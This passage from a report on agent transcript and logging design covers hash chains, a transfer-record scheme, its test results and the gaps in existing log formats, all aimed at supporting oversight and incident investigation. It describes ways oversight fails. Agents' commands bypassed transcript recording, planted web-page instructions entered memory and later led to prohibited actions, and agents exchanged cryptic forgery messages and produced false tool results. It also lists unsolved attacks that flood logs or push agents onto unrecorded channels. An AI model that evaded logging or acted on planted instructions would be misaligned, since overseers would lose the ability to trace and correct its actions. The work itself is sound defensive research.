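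Thieves can also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that earlier that year attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. An evaluator that held raw reasoning from several companies would be a more attractive target.

Working on the provider's premises reduces this risk because the evaluator doesn't need to keep its own copies, but it makes later checking harder. METR wrote much of its Hugging Face report after leaving OpenAI's offices and could not return to the transcripts to settle every detail. For example, METR could not confirm whether one agent that had agreed to a risky experiment went through with it. Letting investigators keep access for a short period while they write their report would help, without letting the data leave the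 premises.

### When investigators can no longer read the text

Even full access helps only if the records are readable. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides the work of overseeing AI into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during training and use, and investigating incidents afterwards. The report, based partly on the 25 expert interviews mentioned earlier, identifies more than twenty ways current oversight could become less effective.

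Experts consider written reasoning the most informative source for monitors at present, and among the evidence most likely to persuade decision-makers to act. Records of actions alone provide basic oversight when a harmful action is obvious. The experts disagreed about whether developers will replace written reasoning with systems that reason entirely in their internal state. AISI warns that this would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight, and that some losses could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

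Memory could become unreadable too. Today's AI systems mostly store memories and communicate with one another in text. Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems might store memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their own weights between sessions. Companies have started using the simplest tools for examining a model's internal state, but the more advanced ones are not ready for most safety-critical work.

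The Hugging Face agents wrote their messages in text, but METR still could not interpret all of them. METR did not know what one agent meant by asking another to "bind" a forgery, and it marked the uncertain parts of its paraphrases. If the agents had exchanged lists of numbers, investigators could have learned from the copy of the board when the agents communicated, but little about what they planned. Investigators might have had to run the model that produced the messages to learn what they meant, and OpenAI had already shut that model down.

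## What a transcript should record

Investigators can work only with what somebody saved, and developers have to choose what to save before they know which sessions will matter. A harness can save enough to rebuild the working context of any call in two main ways. It can save the complete input to every call, or it can save each change to the context, such as a new message or a summary that replaces old messages, with a pointer to one stored copy of the text.

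### Full copies or a record of changes

Full copies of each call's input are easier to use than a record of changes. An investigator who wants to know what a model had in its context when it deleted a folder can open the file for that call. But a harness usually resends the history at every step, so most of each file repeats the one before. If every call adds *a* tokens and the harness removes nothing, the full copies for *n* calls contain *a* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, while the record of changes contains *a* · *n*. For 200 calls that each add 2,000 tokens, the full copies contain 40.2 million tokens and the record of changes contains 400,000.

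UK AISI's *Log Files*, part of the manual for the institute's testing tool Inspect, describes a move towards the second design. Inspect now stores a repeated message once instead of once per call and compresses its logs with a newer method. Together, these changes made the logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller, with a larger reduction for longer tasks.

A record of changes is more fragile because software has to apply the changes to rebuild a context. If the harness records one change incorrectly, every later context can come out wrong. To catch such errors, the harness can also save a hash of the complete input at each call, like the hashes in the billing audits described earlier. If the rebuilt input gives a different hash, the investigator knows not to rely on that input.

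A developer can hash only what the harness sent, but the provider may add text on its own servers. To cover that text, the provider could return a hash of the complete input with each response. If it later showed an auditor the context of a disputed call, the auditor could hash that context and check that it matched the hash returned with the original response.

### What a hash chain proves

A hash chain links records in order by including each record's hash in the calculation of the next. For three records *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ and a hash function H,

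*h*₁ = H(*r*₁), *h*₂ = H(*r*₂, *h*₁), *h*₃ = H(*r*₃, *h*₂).

Here is an invented chain, with the hashes shortened to four characters.

| Record | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to delete nothing without confirmation | 7c1e |
| 2 | The harness replaces 60 messages with a summary that omits this instruction | b290 |
| 3 | The agent deletes 12 files | 45fa |

Suppose someone edits record 2 to say that the summary kept the instruction, which makes the agent look disobedient. The edited record gives a different hash, say 03d8, so anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. If the editor also replaces b290 with 03d8, the hash of record 3 no longer matches. The editor can recompute that hash too, which makes the chain consistent again, but it no longer ends in 45fa.

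Someone therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the editor cannot change it. Without that copy, nobody could tell that record 3 had disappeared, because the first two records form a valid chain on their own. The Agent Flight Recorder, a system that Shah and Kathrotia cite, can post to a public ledger codes that cover whole batches of records. In tests on artificial data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records.

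The chain proves only that the records have not changed since that copy of the hash was made, not that the harness logged everything. If the harness had never recorded the compaction, the user's instruction and the deletion would still form a valid chain of two records. Gaps like this do occur. UK AISI lists a fix in Inspect for a bug that let agents' commands bypass transcript recording.

The chain also does not prove that a record was true when the harness wrote it. The false tool results in the Hugging Face transcripts would have passed, because they were already false when they entered the log.

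### Recording each transfer

Agent logs usually list model calls and tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia propose instead recording each movement of information between the four places where an agent keeps it: the working context, the saved history of the session, the memory that lasts between sessions, and the environment the agent acts on. Eight kinds of transfer move information between these places or pass work to another agent.

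| Transfer | What happens | Main things to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result, file or web page enters the context | Source, trust label, hash, and the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | Rule files, tool descriptions and memories enter the context | A hash of each, and which rules the harness itself enforces |
| Compaction | A summary or placeholder replaces older messages | Which user constraints it kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full text |
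| Memory write | The harness saves a note for later sessions | Where the note came from, who wrote it, and any check of its content |
| Consolidation | Software merges stored notes | The original notes, any limits on their use, and which notes are out of date |
| Action | The agent changes something in the environment | Tool, arguments, time, approval, and how often the agent has used that approval |
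| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Identifiers of the restored files, messages, memories and server cache |
| Delegation | An agent gives a task to another agent | The task, the permissions that go with it, and the result |

A log of tool calls would miss the trouble some of these transfers cause. In consolidation, for example, software may keep a claim but drop the limits its source placed on it, so that a tentative remark becomes a standing permission. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Storing each memory with a label stating how much authority it carried eliminated the unauthorised actions that had followed.

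Every record in the scheme uses the same format:

- the type of transfer, the session, the step, the time and the hash of the previous record;
- who acted, and under which permission or approval;
- identifiers, hashes and labels for the text that went in, including how far to trust it and how sensitive it is;
- the same for the text that came out, with pointers to any full copies;
- the checks that ran, their results, and the user constraints still in force;
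- for actions and rollbacks, identifiers of the saved state and of the server's cache, or a note that the server does not reveal its cache.

A transcript should record times and approvals. When researchers ran a rule-checking program over existing agent logs, they found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included times. The program caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because it could not tell that someone had approved the actions. The transcript should also record how many times each approval is used, because an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash may act on one approval several times.

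The harness writes the records, since a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The agent cannot change the store that holds them. The harness must also independently determine where each text came from. In the same study of existing logs, one planted line defeated a simple source check on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each tool result to the call that produced it solved the problem.

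Most of the checks only compare identifiers or hashes. If a summary rewords a user's instruction, checking that the instruction is still there requires a model, which an attacker can mislead with planted text. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest collecting the user's constraints before any untrusted text enters the context. After compaction, a model checks the summary against that list, and an ordinary program blocks or repairs the summary if something is missing. The log keeps the checking model's prompt and answer so that an auditor can review them.

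The scheme has no field for hidden reasoning. A harness could log the hash of an encrypted reasoning block, as it would for any other text. That would show that the block was there but not what it contained.

### Tracing a failure through five steps

Shah and Kathrotia illustrate the scheme with a chain of failures that spans two sessions.

| What happens | What the records contain |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction | The page's address and a label marking it as untrusted |
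| 2. The long page triggers compaction, and the summary drops a user's rule | The rule, listed as dropped |
| 3. Text from the page goes into the agent's memory | A link from the memory back to the page |
| 4. In a later session, the agent retrieves the memory and does something prohibited | Links from the action to the memory, and the permission the agent used |
| 5. The harness restores the files, but the server keeps its old cache | A restored file state with no new cache identifier |

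An auditor starts from the prohibited action and follows the links back through the memory to the web page. A log of tool calls would contain the action and perhaps the page, but nothing to connect them, especially as they belong to different sessions. The auditor can tell from the fifth record that the repair is incomplete, because the earlier rollback experiments showed that leftover cache can influence what an agent does next.

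Researchers have observed parts of this chain separately. In one experiment, a web agent saved instructions from a single manipulated product page and later followed them on other sites. Shah and Kathrotia say that no benchmark yet tests the whole chain.

### The test on 240 runs

To test the scheme, Shah and Kathrotia wrote a program that sits between the harness and each of its stores and logs all eight transfers. They used 240 runs of several steps each. Half were clean but included events that might look suspicious, such as approved use of special permissions. The other half had planted faults of six kinds, with 20 runs of each:

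- a web page or other source with hidden instructions and a forged label of origin;
- a summary that dropped a constraint;
- a merged memory that lost the limits on its use;
- an approval that the agent used again after a rollback;
- a rollback that left the server's cache in place;
- a helper agent that exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted data.

They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with standard OpenTelemetry spans, which are timed entries for operations such as a model call.

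| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, without checks by a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, full scheme | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

With OpenTelemetry spans, the detector raised 70 alarms, of which 42 were false. It had no lasting record of approvals, so it often flagged actions that someone had permitted. With transfer records and no checks by a model, the detector missed only the 10 runs in which a summary lost a constraint through paraphrasing.

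The scheme needed little storage or processing time. Records averaged 524 bytes, so 1,000 transfers take up about half a megabyte, not counting the stored text. Writing a record typically took 12 to 22 millionths of a second, or 82 millionths for compaction, where the program compares identifiers before and after. Checks by a model are slower and cost extra because each needs another model call.

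The detection figures are much less informative about real failures, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their scheme was built to record. They also removed groups of fields to see how many faults they could still trace. The number fell by 60 without the links between texts, by 40 without the approval and cache fields, and by 18 without the comparison of text before and after a rewrite. These losses add up to 118, the number traced with the full scheme, as one would expect if tracing each planted fault depended on just one group of fields. Tracing a real incident may depend on several groups, or on something nobody thought to log.

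The absence of false alarms is also limited evidence, because with none in 120 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%, or about 250 false alarms in 10,000 runs. Shah and Kathrotia say the scheme still needs testing with live models in real systems. The experiment does establish that ordinary logs lack the information needed to find these six faults, and that recording it adds little overhead.

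### What existing formats capture

OpenTelemetry's format for generative AI is still changing. Wang reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) that the project moved the format to a separate repository in June, still marks it as in development, and had made no official release there by August 21.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the fields in the format, including one for the number of tokens a model used for reasoning. OpenTelemetry's Python software also has a message type for the text of the reasoning, but a log can include that text only if the provider returned it and the developer has turned on content recording. The list has no field for compaction or retracted text. The Python software accepts "content_filter" as the reason a model stopped, so a log can show that a filter cut an answer short.

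When a developer records content, OpenTelemetry requires the messages to be in the order the model received them, but lets logging software filter or shorten them. The format doesn't require a marker where this happens, so readers could mistake an incomplete log for a complete one.

Inspect records much more because it is built to test models. For each model call, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the messages the model received, the available tools, the settings and the output. If Inspect shortens a tool result, the log gives its size before and after. The log also records which person or program approved, rejected or changed a tool call.

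Compaction in Inspect affects only what the model receives, and UK AISI says the harness keeps the full history. An investigator can therefore find what was missing from any one call by comparing the messages sent with that history. One of Inspect's compaction methods removes old reasoning first and then old tool results. By default, it keeps only the latest turn's reasoning and the results of the last three tool calls, so what the model receives can differ greatly from the full history.

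The list of messages in UK AISI's Inspect may still differ from the data sent to the provider. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that ended in an error. This is enough to check that the set-up works, but not to determine what the model received at, say, call 150. Developers can choose to save every raw call, but the log will still lack any answer that the provider withdrew before sending a response, and any encrypted summary in it will be unreadable.

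Other tools fill some of the gaps. In April, Meridian Labs (2026) updated its software for searching Inspect logs to distinguish between reasoning, summaries of reasoning and reasoning that the provider has withheld. Without that distinction, someone searching the logs could mistake a summary for the model's own words. AG2, a framework for building agents, creates an event when compaction starts and another when it succeeds or fails, with the length of the history before and after. Pydantic keeps the dropped text in its saved conversation.

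### What to require of a log

Most of what a good log needs therefore already exists, but it is spread across different formats. The table marks which requirements have a source and which are inferences from the cases in earlier sections.

| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Mark every place where software removed, shortened or replaced text, with the time, length and reason | AG2 for compaction, UK AISI for tool results; inference for reasoning and retracted output |
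| Keep the text that compaction removed | Shah and Kathrotia, Pydantic, UK AISI |
| Keep retracted text | Inference |
| Record the version of every inserted instruction and memory | Shah and Kathrotia |
| Keep the wording of each version | Inference |
| Label reasoning as raw, summarised or withheld | Meridian Labs |
| Record whether earlier reasoning was still in the context | Inference |
| After a rollback, record which server cache is in use | Shah and Kathrotia |
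| Store sensitive text separately, with its own access rules | OpenTelemetry, Shah and Kathrotia |
| Delete text on a fixed date | Inference; Shah and Kathrotia ask only for a retention policy |

Markers probably do the most good for the least effort. In the invented session where an agent deleted a folder of customer uploads, the developer's log contained a warning that the model never received. A note beside the folder listing, giving its length before and after the cut, would have pointed to the real cause. Developers can already add some markers by saving the fields in which OpenAI and Anthropic report removing earlier reasoning.

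For inserted instructions, a transcript should include a hash of the text the server actually used. The hash changes whenever the text does, while a name or version number can stay the same. Providers that keep their instructions secret could still publish the hash and the time of each change. Users of Claude Code would then have known that both the model and its instructions changed on April 16, even without reading the new length limit. xAI's users would have had a record that somebody altered Grok's prompt in the middle of the night.

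Logs have to be kept long enough for problems that are discovered late. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a rule that deleted logs after 30 days might have destroyed the evidence before then. Investigators also need a way to suspend deletion for sessions under review.

Shah and Kathrotia say that a product must keep the messages behind a stored memory for as long as it keeps the memory, since otherwise nobody can trace where the memory came from. A product that deletes messages on a fixed date would then have to delete the memory too, or mark it as having no known source.

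### Objections, and what a tiered record answers

The obvious objection is that this record creates a large store of sensitive text. One response is to divide it into tiers with different readers and deletion dates. OpenTelemetry supports separating the log's entries from the text they refer to, as do Shah and Kathrotia. The third tier below is an inference from the particular risks of raw reasoning and retracted output.

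| Tier | Contents | Readers | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Times, markers, lengths, versions and hashes | Developers, monitors and auditors; users get simple notices | Last |
| Ordinary text | Messages, tool results, summaries and instructions | Staff with a stated reason, and auditors | On a fixed date |
| Restricted text | Raw reasoning and retracted output | Automated monitors, a few named staff at the provider, and investigators | On an earlier fixed date, unless under review |

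Deleting the text does not break the hash chain if the chain covers only the entries in the first tier. An auditor can still confirm that a summary replaced 60 messages on a certain day, though not what they contained. But an ordinary hash can reveal short or predictable text. Someone with the hash of a phone number can try every possible number until one matches. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keyed hashes for identifiers, because nobody can test guesses against them without the secret key.

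The objection about personal data is the hardest to answer fully. The tiers limit who can read private details and for how long, but the details still exist, including some that the user deleted or never saw. Panfilov and colleagues found that people publish logs that contain secrets, so software that exports a session for sharing should leave out the restricted tier unless the user deliberately includes it.

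For the same reason, a provider might split the power to open restricted text between two organisations. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national system for identifying agents in which two public agencies each hold part of the link between an agent and its owner. Anyone who wants to identify the owner needs a legal order against both agencies.

The tiers alone do not work for customers with zero-retention agreements, because the provider has promised to keep nothing. A provider could send the restricted text back in encrypted form, as it already does with reasoning, and let the customer decide how long to store it. Investigators would then need the customer's copy and the provider's key. This protects the customer's control over the data, but it also lets a customer destroy evidence of its own misuse, and it fails if the provider has retired the key. Whether the provider could keep even a bare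 event record would depend on the contract.

Tiered access would address most of the worry about competitors, because a list of times, lengths and hashes is of little use for training a rival model, and only the provider and a few investigators could read the raw reasoning. The drawback is that ordinary customers would know exactly where reasoning was missing from their logs but still could not read it.

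Storage is not a strong objection to recording text. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million runs a day with 1,000 transfers each would produce about half a terabyte of event records. The text itself takes more room, but storing each message once removes most of the repetition, and fixed deletion dates keep the total from growing without limit. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen need much more storage. Their screenshots can take hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes per 1,000 transfers, and nobody can fetch a past screen again. Shah and Kathrotia suggest saving only the relevant part of the screen or the changes from one image to the next.

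The last objection is that the log becomes a target. Tiers help against a thief who gets into the event records, but they put the most sensitive text in one place. An attacker might also flood the log with meaningless events or steer the agent into using a channel that the harness does not record. Shah and Kathrotia list both attacks as unsolved.

The scheme also assumes that whoever runs the harness and the log is honest. When a company's own conduct is under investigation, that honesty is in doubt. An outside body could hold the latest hashes so that the company could not rewrite old records unnoticed. To detect events that the company never recorded, the outside body would need independent data to compare with the log, such as the number of calls and tokens for which the provider billed its customers.
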